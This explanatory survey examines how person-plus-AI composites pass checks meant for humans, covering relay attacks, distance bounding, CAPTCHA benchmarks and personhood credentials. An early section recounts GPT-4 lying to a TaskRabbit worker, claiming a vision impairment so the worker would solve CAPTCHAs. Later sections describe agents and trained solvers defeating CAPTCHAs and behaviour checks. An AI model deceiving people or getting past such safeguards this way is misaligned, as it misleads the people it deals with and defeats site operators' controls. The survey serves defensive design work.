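# Human-AI hybrid adversaries and checks that verify only one component

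## Background: how a composite passes a check on one of its parts

A check is any procedure that admits, approves or clears an actor after testing one property of it. For example, a website might require visitors to solve a puzzle before they can open an account, and a hospital might require a doctor to sign a treatment plan that software drafted. Such procedures usually rest on the unstated assumption that whoever has the tested property will also be the one who acts afterwards. A composite is a person and one or more AI systems acting together towards one goal. The assumption fails for a composite because one member can supply the tested property while another does the rest of the work.

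A well-known case comes from early tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Researchers gave the program a small budget and a login for TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. They told it to hire someone to open an account for it at a business that solves CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, reproduces the exchange. The worker opened the account, but when the program tried to log in, it met a CAPTCHA. It could not process images, so it sent the worker a screenshot. The worker replied "2nd, 6th and 7th". The program entered that answer and met a second puzzle. When it asked for help again, the worker asked whether the client was a robot. The program said it was not, claimed to have a vision impairment, and then sent the second screenshot, which the worker also answered.

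The run is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could do unaided, because a researcher operated the browser by hand. When the program's output proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The second answer also arrived after the puzzle had expired, so the program never got in. Still, the run contains a complete example of a relay, which means passing a challenge to someone who can answer it and returning that answer as one's own.

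Programs may no longer need a person to pass a CAPTCHA. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) describes Reddit screenshots that appeared to show OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent getting past Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" check by itself, but it notes that the report had not been independently verified. Many other checks test for things that programs still lack, such as a body, a passport or a legally valid signature, so they still need a person to pass those.

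### Relays in chess and in cryptography

The relay is much older than AI. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015) traces it to the chess grandmaster problem, which the mathematician John Conway posed in 1976. A little girl plays two grandmasters at once by post, taking Black against the first and White against the second. She sends the first master's opening move to the second as her own, sends the second's reply back to the first, and continues this way until the games end. The masters are in effect playing each other, so she either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. Either way, she scores one point out of two without needing any skill at chess.

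Identification protocols have the same weakness. In the 1980s the cryptographers Feige, Fiat and Shamir designed a scheme in which a card proves that it holds a secret key without revealing anything about the key. The New York Times quoted Shamir as saying that he could use such a card in a Mafia-owned shop a million times and the owners still could not impersonate him. At a 1987 conference Yvo Desmedt and two colleagues showed that the owners could, and named the trick "mafia fraud".

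*Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) describes how the attack works. Suppose Anna pays at a shop with a dishonest owner while the owner's accomplice, at a jeweller's, claims to be Anna. The jeweller's terminal issues a challenge that only Anna's card can answer. The accomplice radios it to the shop owner, whose terminal presents it to Anna's card as the shop's own challenge. The owner radios the card's answer back, and the jeweller accepts the accomplice as Anna. The attack works without breaking a cipher or copying a key. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) defines the fraud as one in which the attacker neither alters the messages nor understands them. Stronger cryptography therefore gives no protection, and neither does making the shop identify itself to Anna, since the accomplices can forward those messages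 as well.

In both examples, a correct answer shows the verifier that the applicant either produced it or got it from someone else in time, but not that the applicant could have produced it alone. The jeweller has good evidence that Anna's card is active somewhere, but none about who is at the counter.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a version in which Anna cooperates, answering a border officer's questions by radio so that someone else can enter the country under her name. They call this "terrorist fraud". She can also rent out her card, which gives her an alibi for whatever the borrower does with it. They cite a remark by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons that such a system "is identifying the key rather than the individual".

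The same paper points out that users who choose their own keys can register several, each under a false name. Security researchers now call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to gain influence or evade limits. Such attacks are the main target of personhood credentials, which certify that the holder is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer.

### Why a clock catches devices but rarely people

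One remedy Bengio and colleagues proposed was to isolate the applicant. The verifier puts the card in a metal box that blocks radio signals and opens it only when the protocol has finished. Banning phones from an examination hall works on the same principle. But isolation is usually impractical for a card at a shop door or a visitor to a website, so cryptographers turned to timing.

The standard method is distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993. The verifier sends a single bit, starts a clock and stops it when the reply arrives. Let T be the measured round-trip time, p the time the device needs to work out its reply, and c the speed of light. Nothing travels faster than light, so the device can be no further away than

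d = c × (T − p) / 2.

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a lock that accepts only cards within 10 metres must receive the reply within about 67 nanoseconds, the time for a 20-metre round trip, plus the processing time. An accomplice with a radio link to a card 3 kilometres away would add at least 20 microseconds, roughly 300 times that limit. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) notes that relaying can only make the card seem further away. The attacker can instead guess each bit, which works half the time, so the verifier repeats the exchange. The chance of guessing every bit over n rounds is (1/2)^n, which falls below one in a million after twenty rounds.

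Avoine and colleagues note that these protocols detect unexpected delay, from which the verifier infers a relay. The inference is only as good as the verifier's knowledge of p. If a protocol allowed a card one millisecond to compute, and an attacker made the card run twice as fast, the 500 microseconds saved would be enough to relay signals to and from a card 75 kilometres away. Designers therefore keep the timed step very simple. The threat is practical, since researchers have relayed signals from contactless cards and from the keyless entry systems of modern cars.

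With a human in place of the card, p grows from nanoseconds to seconds and varies from person to person. In *Three-Way Dissection of a Game-CAPTCHA*, Mohamed, Sachdeva and colleagues (2013) timed 40 people on simple drag-and-drop puzzles. Average times ranged from 4.4 seconds for the quickest game to 9.1 for the slowest. A relay over the internet might add 300 milliseconds. Light could travel 45,000 kilometres out and back in that time, which is further than the distance between any two points on Earth, but the delay is hard to detect when answers take several seconds.

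A tighter time limit would mostly hurt honest users. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use and found that solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds with each year of age. At that rate, a 65-year-old needs about 3.6 seconds more than a 25-year-old, which is twelve times the relay delay the website is trying to detect. Average solving times also differed by as much as 57.5% depending on whether people met the puzzle on its own or while opening an account.

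The puzzles that Mohamed and colleagues studied were an exception, because their pieces moved and a snapshot sent to a helper was out of date by the time the helper clicked. The researchers tested this with 20 people, and favored the attacker by putting the program and the helper on the same machine to remove network delay. Helpers still took more than two seconds to react. They failed to finish between 9% and 40% of games, depending on the type, whereas people playing directly finished all of them. The researchers could not rule out a relay that streamed the game live, although they thought it too cumbersome to attract attackers. The design also did little against software working alone, since a program they wrote could solve a game every time, at human speed, once it had learned it.

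Timing can also work where the signal contains no thinking time. A staffing agency believed it had hired a remote systems administrator in Arizona, and Amazon sent him a laptop. The heise online article *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reported that keystrokes from the laptop took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers, rather than the normal few dozen, and that the company traced the work to a North Korean. Amazon was already looking for such workers, and its security chief thought it would have missed him if it hadn't been, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*.

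### Four kinds of composite

People and machines divide the work in different ways, and a check that copes with one division may miss another.

Sometimes software relies on a person to supply an answer or do physical work. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent helping to run a convention that paid a person to deliver more beer when supplies ran low. The article is about RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 where software can search people's profiles, post a task and pay when it is done. By July, more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own count in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). These people have no reliable way to tell who or what has hired them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings and traced 99 of them to channels built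 for programs. All 99 were labeled "human" in the field for the type of poster. Some of those labels may have been correct, since people can use these channels too, but workers could not tell from the field whether a person or a program had posted the task.

A person can also set up an identity for a machine to use. For example, someone might open a social media account, solve the CAPTCHA at registration, and have a program post news links under that name from then on.

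When a person directs and a machine executes, the person supplies the intention. For example, a traveller tells an agent to find and book a cheap flight, and the agent fills in all the forms. Mehta and Deshkumar found the same division of work, where "the human provides intent", among operators who used the automated channels to post fraudulent jobs.

The machine can also make the decision and the person approve it. For example, lending software recommends refusing an application, and a bank clerk clicks to confirm. Many organisations have a "human in the loop" rule, which requires a person to review or approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. An auditor who looks for the approval will find it in the file whether or not the clerk read the application.

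By 2010, researchers were calling such mixtures "cyborgs". Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, sorted accounts into humans, bots and cyborgs, which they defined as bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots. They trained a classifier on the timing of posts, their content and the software that sent them, and tested it on 1,000 hand-labelled accounts of each type. It labelled no human as a bot and no bot as a human. Every error involved cyborgs, and it identified only 83% of them correctly, against 95% of humans and 94% of bots. It then classified some 500,000 accounts as 48.7% human, 37.5% cyborg and 13.8% bot. Those shares are rough, given the error rate, but they suggest that composites were common. Most were probably harmless. Many belonged to companies that automated their announcements and had staff reply to customers, and a website that banned every composite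 would have removed these accounts along with the spammers.

### Three gaps

Composites get through checks by way of three gaps, and a single check can have more than one of them.

One way a composite can pass a check is for one party to be tested and another to act. The TaskRabbit worker read the images, but the program used the login. Anna's card answered the check, but the accomplice took the jewels. Distance bounding makes this harder with devices, because the device that answers has to be close by. It doesn't prevent the use of a rented card, because the card really is at the door, carried by someone other than its owner.

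Another gap lies between the time of the test and the time of the act. Mafia fraud has to happen live, because Anna's answers are useless once her session ends. A long-lived account removes that constraint. Chu and colleagues observed that in 2010 Twitter required a CAPTCHA only at registration. After that, a program with the password could do most of what a person could, so one human answer could cover years of automated posting. Testing more often would shrink the gap but be more intrusive. Bengio and colleagues thought that, without checks of the holder's body, stopping people from renting out identity cards would require identity controls as frequent as those of a police state.

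The last gap, between the ability tested and the ability that matters, can exist even when nobody relays anything. A text CAPTCHA tests whether someone can read distorted letters. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) explains that free web services give out accounts on the understanding that each belongs to an individual who will look at advertisements in return. A spammer with thousands of accounts violates that understanding even if a real person solved each CAPTCHA by hand. Solver services, businesses that return CAPTCHA answers for a fee, mostly worked that way at the time. The bank clerk's click has the same defect, because it shows that an employee was at the keyboard but not that the employee exercised the judgement the applicant is relying on.

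## The view that a check can detect a human

In November 1999 the technology website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. The poll recorded voters' network addresses to prevent anyone from voting twice. Students at Carnegie Mellon nevertheless wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) gives the poll as its first example of why websites need a test that only people can pass.

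Testing directly for a human has some advantages. Visitors don't need a passport, phone number or existing account, so people who lack documents or want to stay anonymous can still get in. A puzzle is also easy to replace. As von Ahn and colleagues pointed out, a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time a visitor has to answer it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

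Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass, since on a mechanistic view the human brain is itself such a program. The 2003 paper therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. The designer picks a problem that AI researchers have failed to solve, then proves that any program passing the test would also solve that problem. Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if

- at least a fraction α of people pass it with a probability greater than β, and
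- anyone with a program that passes it with a probability greater than η could use that program to solve a hard AI problem.

Only experiments can establish the first condition. The second depends on expert opinion, because a problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. The designer must also publish the test's code and may keep secret only the random choices made for each visitor. A test that relied on a secret collection of pictures would not qualify, since anyone who obtained the collection could pass without advancing AI.

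The paper therefore called CAPTCHAs a win-win situation. Either a CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. The second outcome had already occurred with Yahoo's test, which asked people opening email accounts to read a distorted word. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that read the word correctly about 80% of the time, which the paper described as encouraging progress in text recognition.

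An imperfect test can also work, as long as people succeed more often than programs, because a website can set several puzzles and admit whoever gets enough of them right. A program that passes one puzzle in ten will pass two in a row only once in a hundred tries. If β is the success rate of people and η that of programs, the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², so halving the gap quadruples the number of puzzles.

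All of this assumes that the party answering is either a person or a program. In the paper's security definition, the attacker is a program. The paper considers a person and a program working together only in a passage about hiding messages in pictures, which says the two could decode a message jointly, though probably too slowly to be practical. The win-win argument leaves out what happens in a relay like the one through the TaskRabbit worker, where the program gets in without anyone having solved an AI problem, because a person read the puzzle.

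### What four common tests measure

In an image puzzle, a server shows the visitor perhaps nine photographs, and the visitor must select every one that shows a motorcycle. If the selection matches the server's labels, the server sends the visitor's browser a short-lived code, which the website confirms with the puzzle's provider before opening an account. A pass is evidence that someone or something recognised the motorcycles.

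Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visits instead of giving visitors a puzzle. A script on the page gathers information about the visit and sends it to Google. When the visitor does something important, such as logging in, the website requests a score from Google between 0 (probably a bot) and 1 (probably a legitimate visitor). The default threshold is 0.5, and the website's operator decides what happens below it, such as requiring a second login step. The score is a statistical estimate of whether the visit looks normal, and it doesn't depend on the visitor completing a task that only a person could do.

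Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser by running small programs in it that perform short calculations and look for features that real browsers have. This catches simple scripts that send requests without a browser, but many AI agents operate an ordinary browser, which has those features. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five invisible checks, including reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile, and found significant differences in how well they detected such agents. Roundtable sells one of the five, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

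A live face check tests whether a person is physically present. World, a company that enrols people by scanning their irises, introduced a check of this kind for Zoom calls in October 2026. It compares the face on the call with a picture taken at enrolment, and if the two match, the other participants see a badge. The badge is much better evidence that a human is present than a puzzle or a score, but it doesn't show where the participant's words come from. A job applicant with a badge could read out answers that a language model writes on the screen.

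### How often models pass on their own

Most research on unaided machines concerns puzzles. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites and sorted them into 18 types to find out which ones agents meet in practice. The researchers then simulated browsing by following links at random, so that common types counted for more in the results. A small model they trained on synthetic puzzles scored 9.4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model they tested. The commercial models are now old, but later work has also found that training on puzzles can matter more than model size.

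For example, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people solved 94.1% of them, while three commercial models, including GPT-5.4, solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. An open model with 9 billion parameters solved 11.4% at first, largely because it rarely pressed the submit button. After training on other puzzles of the same types, it solved 71.7%, more than any of the commercial models. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) raised another open model's success rate from about 30% to over 80% on seven types, but the improvement carried over unevenly to types it had not practised.

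Changing a CAPTCHA's pictures may not stop an automated solver for long. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) built a solver that paired a fast image classifier with a slower general model, which took over when the classifier was unsure. The solver labelled 85.4% of held-out pictures correctly across 16 categories. The researchers then altered the pictures to confuse the classifier, as a defender might, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The general model could still recognize most of the altered pictures, and retraining the classifier on the general model's answers brought its accuracy back to 65%. In a simulated year, the defender changed the alterations every month, and the solver recovered each time.

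The most recent results concern harder puzzles. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes older CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved. The paper, published in November, introduces 125 tasks that require understanding three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. Models saw only screenshots and acted with a mouse and keyboard. Each task came in three versions, and most models ran at medium reasoning effort.

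| | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved in all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.5% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 32.0% | 7.2% |

This is the best current evidence that a gap remains, but it probably overstates the gap's size. The human participants were three of the paper's authors, who had not built the tasks but were not typical web users. More reasoning also greatly improved some models' results. On one version of each task, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest to 74.4% at its highest.

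Training helped here too: 55,000 worked examples raised the share of tasks a small open model solved from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly more than Kimi K3. A program generates each task, so it can produce unlimited practice material with solutions. The 2003 rule that a test's code must be public therefore lets attackers generate their own training data, a drawback not discussed when the rule was proposed.

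Repeating the puzzle would still separate people from GPT-6 Astra in principle. Suppose a website wants to turn away at most 5% of people and admit the model at most 5% of the time. If the results of each puzzle are independent and follow the rates in the table, the website would have to set 33 puzzles and require at least 29 correct answers. People took 33 seconds per puzzle on average, so opening an account would take about 18 minutes.

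A website can also look at how a visitor produced the answer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June with rules that accept a correct answer only if the clicks and drags behind it look plausible. On eight types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 45%. By October, models could pass many of these checks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with different agent software on nine types of behaviour-checked puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 76.7% with the best software, and GPT-5.5 scored between 26.7% and 80%, depending on the software. The low scores in June were partly due to the software that carried out the models' decisions. The rules are simpler than the detection systems that companies use, so these rates may not hold on real websites.

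Behaviour checks make a relay harder when the human supplies only the answer. The TaskRabbit worker named the right pictures but left the clicking to the other side, which a behaviour check might detect. If the worker had also done the clicking, the check would have had nothing to detect.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Many defenders of CAPTCHAs accept that machines can solve them and argue that a test only has to make abuse more expensive. hCaptcha, a company that sells such tests, takes this position in its February 2026 post *hCaptcha CAPTCHAs: Highly Effective Against Bots and Agents in 2026*, which draws on recent attack data. It says puzzles raise attackers' costs and slow attacks, which reduces their total volume. It adds that most visitors to its paying customers' websites never see a puzzle because invisible checks have already cleared them.

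The argument is sound but limited. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, an attacker pays c/q on average for each success. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 74.1%, that is 1.35c. The model's failures raise the average cost by only about a third, so the protection depends mostly on what a single attempt costs.

General-purpose agents can need considerable time and computation. In the October experiments, GPT-5.5 with the most successful software took 112 seconds and about 38,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per attempt. At that rate, a single agent would need about 34 days and a billion tokens to cast MIT's 21,156 votes in the Slashdot poll with a puzzle before each one. That would probably deter students with a grudge, but an attacker with money could run a hundred agents at once and finish in about eight hours.

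Specialised solvers are much cheaper. Salman and Bicakci's classifier took 4 milliseconds per picture and their general model took 225 milliseconds, and both ran on the researchers' own hardware with no fee per answer. Attackers can also hire people, so they never need to pay more for a machine's answer than a person would charge. Meanwhile, a million honest visitors would spend about 9,200 hours on the puzzles, at 33 seconds each.

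The cost argument also depends on volume, because cost deters someone who needs thousands of accounts but hardly deters a person who solves one puzzle and hands one account to a program.

### Asking again: the Human Challenge Oracle

One response to that handover is to keep testing for as long as an account is in use, as *Human Challenge Oracle* (Maleki, Sainz and Legarda, 2026) proposes. Its system divides time into windows and sends each account at least one new challenge per window, such as matching a distorted image, reading a random phrase aloud or following a moving target. The user has to answer within seconds, and an account without a correct answer becomes inactive for that window. Cryptography binds each challenge to one account and one window, so nobody can store answers or use one answer for two accounts.

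If an attacker has m people, and each can answer at most τ challenges per window, then the number of accounts the attacker can keep active is at most

s = m × τ.

Doubling the number of fake accounts therefore doubles the human work required in every window. Repeating the test in each window also shortens the time between the test and the act, so a person can no longer open an account and leave it to a program for years without returning.

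A hired person could still answer the challenges, because the system ties each challenge to an account and cannot tell whether the same person answers every time. Maleki and colleagues' model allows for this. Their attacker can recruit people through "incentives, coercion, or paid outsourcing" and can use relays. Their deadlines ranged from 5 to 30 seconds, so the fraction of a second that a relay adds would rarely matter. They claim only that the attacker's costs rise in proportion to the number of accounts.

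The strength of that protection depends on τ, which the paper treats as a small constant. In its experiment, the slowest type of challenge took people 14.5 seconds on average. If the window is a day and the challenges arrive one after another, a worker on an eight-hour shift could answer enough of them to keep almost 2,000 accounts active. An hourly window would cut that to about 250, but honest users would then have to answer every hour. A system can avoid this trade-off by making everyone answer at the same moment, as the blockchain project Idena does with its puzzles.

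The proof also assumes that machines almost always fail, and the evidence for that is limited. Thirty people passed between 85% and 100% of the challenges, depending on the type, while several unnamed vision-language models passed between roughly 0% and 18% of the same challenges. The proof treats the machines' contribution as negligible, but at an 18% pass rate, nearly one in five fake accounts would survive a window without human help.

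Some of the failures occurred because the models were slow. They took around 20 seconds on the types they could attempt, and Salman and Bicakci's solver suggests that specialised software could be far quicker. The models scored close to zero at reading phrases aloud and following moving targets, but models of this kind usually take in pictures and return text, so the result is weak evidence about software that can speak or control a pointer.

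Maleki and colleagues did not test people and AI working together, which they list as a limitation of their study. The system requires a person with a single account to give one short answer per window, and a program can do everything between answers.

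## The view that a check should limit what each person can do

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) want a check to limit how many accounts each person can have. They accept that the holder of a personhood credential may use AI, or even give it the whole account.

Their example is a dating site that gives each credential holder one verified account. A holder could still have an AI agent run a romance scam from that account. But the scammer would have one profile instead of many at once, and couldn't open another if the site banned it.

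The argument is strongest where the harm depends on numbers. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality in 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million. If the commission had accepted only one comment per person, whoever ran the bots would have needed credentials from nearly 18 million people. A limit of one per person is also far tighter than the Human Challenge Oracle's limit, under which one worker could keep almost 2,000 accounts active with daily windows.

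A limit does little when an attacker needs only one account. The North Korean who worked through Amazon's laptop, for example, needed only one job. A personhood credential also doesn't show who its holder is, so a website can't use it to tell whether a user is impersonating someone else. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the website to ban impersonators after it catches them.

### The two requirements

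Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential system by two requirements:

- **Credential limits.** An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. It also makes credentials expire, or regularly checks that the original holder still has them, so that stolen or transferred ones stop working.
- **Unlinkable pseudonyms.** The holder appears at each website under a pseudonym that exists only there. Websites cannot connect one person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records with the issuer.

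The limit applies per issuer, so a person who enrols with three issuers can have three credentials. The design also assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. The assumption about cryptography holds only while the scheme and key length remain secure.

Choosing how long a credential lasts involves the same trade-off as choosing the Oracle's windows. According to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026), one face check keeps World's Zoom badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days.

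### How a website counts people it cannot recognise

The two requirements seem to conflict, because a website must detect repeat visits by the same person without learning who that person is. *Anonymous credentials* (2026), a primer by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares the solution to a wristband at a club. The doorkeeper checks a guest's identity card and hands over a plain band, and the bartender looks only at the band. But anyone can copy a digital band perfectly, so each one needs a serial number that works only once. The issuer must not know this number, or it could later recognise the guest.

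David Chaum solved this problem in the 1980s with the blind signature, which lets an issuer sign a number without seeing it. A toy version uses only remainders after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, where 7 is the secret key. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power, which gives back the original number.

1. The user's phone picks a serial number, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
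2. The issuer checks the user's identity and signs the 7. Since 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, it returns 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. The phone later gives a website the pair 5 and 14. The website finds that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, accepts the pair, and stores the 5 so that it can refuse a second use.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. Pooling their records doesn't help, because a different serial number with a different blinding number could also have produced the 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. The second part of *Anonymous credentials* (2026) describes Privacy Pass, a standard that works this way, and says billions of people probably use it every day without knowing.

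Each such token works only once, so a person needs a new one for every visit. A person can instead reuse one credential with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the version that Adler and colleagues sketch, the issuer publishes a list with one public key for each person enrolled. The matching secret key stays on that person's phone. The phone proves to a website that it holds a secret key matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.

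That proof alone would let one person open any number of accounts, since the website couldn't tell one holder from another. The phone therefore adds a nullifier, a tag it computes from the secret key and the website's name:

tag = F(secret key, website).

The function F gives results that look random but are always the same for the same inputs. The phone also proves that it computed the tag correctly. If someone tries to register twice with the same forum, the tag repeats and the forum refuses the second registration. The same person has a different tag at another website, and nobody can match the two.

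Green's primer shows how to allow more than one use. The phone computes F(secret key, date, i) and proves that the counter i lies between 0 and N − 1. If N is 100, a person has 100 different tags each day, and the 101st use has to repeat one. The limit also applies to a thief who copies the key, since every copy produces the same 100 tags. Without the limit, theft would be disastrous, because a website cannot detect that an anonymous credential is suddenly being used all over the world.

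### Where the guarantee of one per person comes from

Cryptography can preserve a limit of one per person, but someone has to establish it at enrolment. World, which is developed by the company Tools for Humanity, does so with a device called the Orb. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes the company's description of the process, in which the Orb photographs a person's eyes and face, turns the iris images into a code, and checks that the person has never enrolled before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone. The company says the Orb deletes its own copy. It uses multi-party computation to protect fragments of the codes, which lets several computers work on them together without any of them seeing a whole code.

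An advantage of the iris scan is that nearly everyone has irises, whereas many people lack a passport. But World also offers weaker checks. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels (a selfie, a government document and the Orb) and says each client company decides which one to require. How well a World ID guarantees uniqueness therefore depends on the level the company chooses. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, produces a single-use nullifier specific to each service.

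In-person events can limit each person to one credential without special hardware or documents. If every event starts at the same hour, nobody can attend two, so organisers can give each person in the room one credential. Everyone has to attend again when the credentials expire, though. Adler and colleagues mention such "pseudonym parties" as a way to choose the first members of a web of trust, who then vouch for other people. Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have enrolled only once, since a person with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

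States have already done much of this work by registering their residents and issuing them identity documents. Adler and colleagues suggest building credentials on those documents, and note that British Columbia already issues something similar.

PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, relies on accounts that people already have. Tarre (2026) reports in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard* that Cloudflare announced the project in June 2026 with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. Mozilla's reasoning in *PACT* (2026) is that bots do harm by operating beyond human scale, so a website doesn't need to identify visitors if it can confirm that each one is below a rate limit.

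In PACT, the user's browser gets anonymous endorsements from an "Anchor", a service where the user has, for example, a paid subscription or a verified phone number. The browser exchanges one of these for a credential from a "Moderator", which sets the rate limit for a website and is often the website itself. The credential contains a counter that the Moderator can raise after good behaviour and lower after abuse, but cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof hides which Anchor vouched for the user, so every newcomer has to start with an allowance suited to the least reliable Anchor. The design is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

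PACT limits accounts rather than people. Mozilla calls email addresses and phone numbers "naturally scarce", while Adler and colleagues reject both because one person can acquire too many. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Each new identity only has to take some money or effort to get if the goal is to slow down a program that copies a million pages. But an online poll needs exactly one identity per person, because someone with four subscriptions might vote four times.

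### The Clear Human Web and its bound

In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) works out a per-person limit for websites in general, using the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents by December 2026. Each wallet contains identity data that is unique within the issuing state. If people showed this data directly to websites, the sites could recognise them across the web, and each site would have to register under EU rules. Porcelli therefore puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites.

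1. Once per epoch, the period for which a quota is valid, the wallet proves to the issuer that it holds valid identity data. It also supplies a pseudonym that it has created for that issuer.
2. The issuer records the pseudonym and signs a fixed number of blinded tokens, k, which the browser stores.
3. When the person visits a website, the website names the issuers it trusts and the browser sends it one token.
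4. The website checks the signature, refuses any token it has seen before, and opens a session in which the person can read without spending more tokens.

The system is meant to have five properties:

- **Admission by persons.** A person with state identity data vouches for every visit and for the publisher of every website.
- **No identity.** No website, issuer or state learns from the protocol who reads or publishes what.
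- **Unlinkability.** Nobody can connect two visits by the same person, whether to one website or to several.
- **Bounded multiplicity.** A person can appear on one website as at most k visitors per epoch.
- **Delegation tolerance.** People may let programs act within their own quotas, but programs that nobody vouches for stay out.

The fourth property becomes a sum when a website accepts several issuers. Let N be the number of separate visitors that person p can be on website s during epoch e, and let kᵢ be the quota of issuer i. Then

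N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ, summed over every issuer i that website s accepts.

For example, one person can appear as at most ten visitors to a website that accepts two issuers with a quota of five each. If sessions last two hours and the website allows each visitor 60 pages an hour, that person and any programs they use can fetch at most 1,200 pages in the epoch.

Quotas as small as five would be impractical with these tokens. The issuer cannot see where people spend them, and a browser that protects its user's privacy spends each token only once, so the quota has to cover all of a person's reading. Someone who opens sessions on 50 websites a day would need 1,500 tokens for a 30-day epoch, and could spend them all on a single website. Porcelli acknowledges that issuers would have to set k well above what reading requires. The paper's ideal version replaces the tokens with a zero-knowledge proof and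 a separate pseudonym for each website, so that each person would count as exactly one visitor to each website. Wallets cannot do this yet.

The bound also holds only if every accepted issuer is honest. An issuer that signs tokens without checking identities, or signs more than its quota, breaks the limit at every website that trusts it until those websites stop accepting its key. Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list of trusted issuers.

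The other condition is that each person has only one pseudonym with each issuer, which present EU wallets do not enforce. According to Porcelli, the current technical rules require a wallet to let its user hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete them at will. Each new pseudonym gets a fresh quota, so the formula cannot limit what each person can do until wallets limit pseudonyms. With three pseudonyms at each of the two issuers in the example, one person could be 30 visitors instead of ten, and the wallet would not prevent a fourth pseudonym. An issuer could count the identity credentials it sees instead, but it would then be recognising people by their credentials, which the design is meant to avoid. Counting credentials would also fail once wallets show a different copy each time. The EU's documents list a limit on pseudonyms as a later requirement.

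### Why a rented token looks like a delegated one

Suppose one person lets an assistant program collect news with her tokens, while another sells his tokens to a spammer. In each case the website receives a random number with a valid signature and then deals with a program. The token records neither the payment nor the program's purpose. If it recorded who was using it and why, the website would learn what the second and third properties are supposed to hide.

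Porcelli accepts this because the quota covers both cases. Everything a seller can rent out comes from the seller's own allowance, so renting moves identities from one person to another without creating any. With a quota of one, sellers would give up their only appearance on a website for that epoch. That is a real loss for someone who uses the website but not for someone who never visits it, so the protection depends on how cheaply non-users will sell. Porcelli calls the record of earlier systems a warning, including that of Idena, where people rented out their keys.

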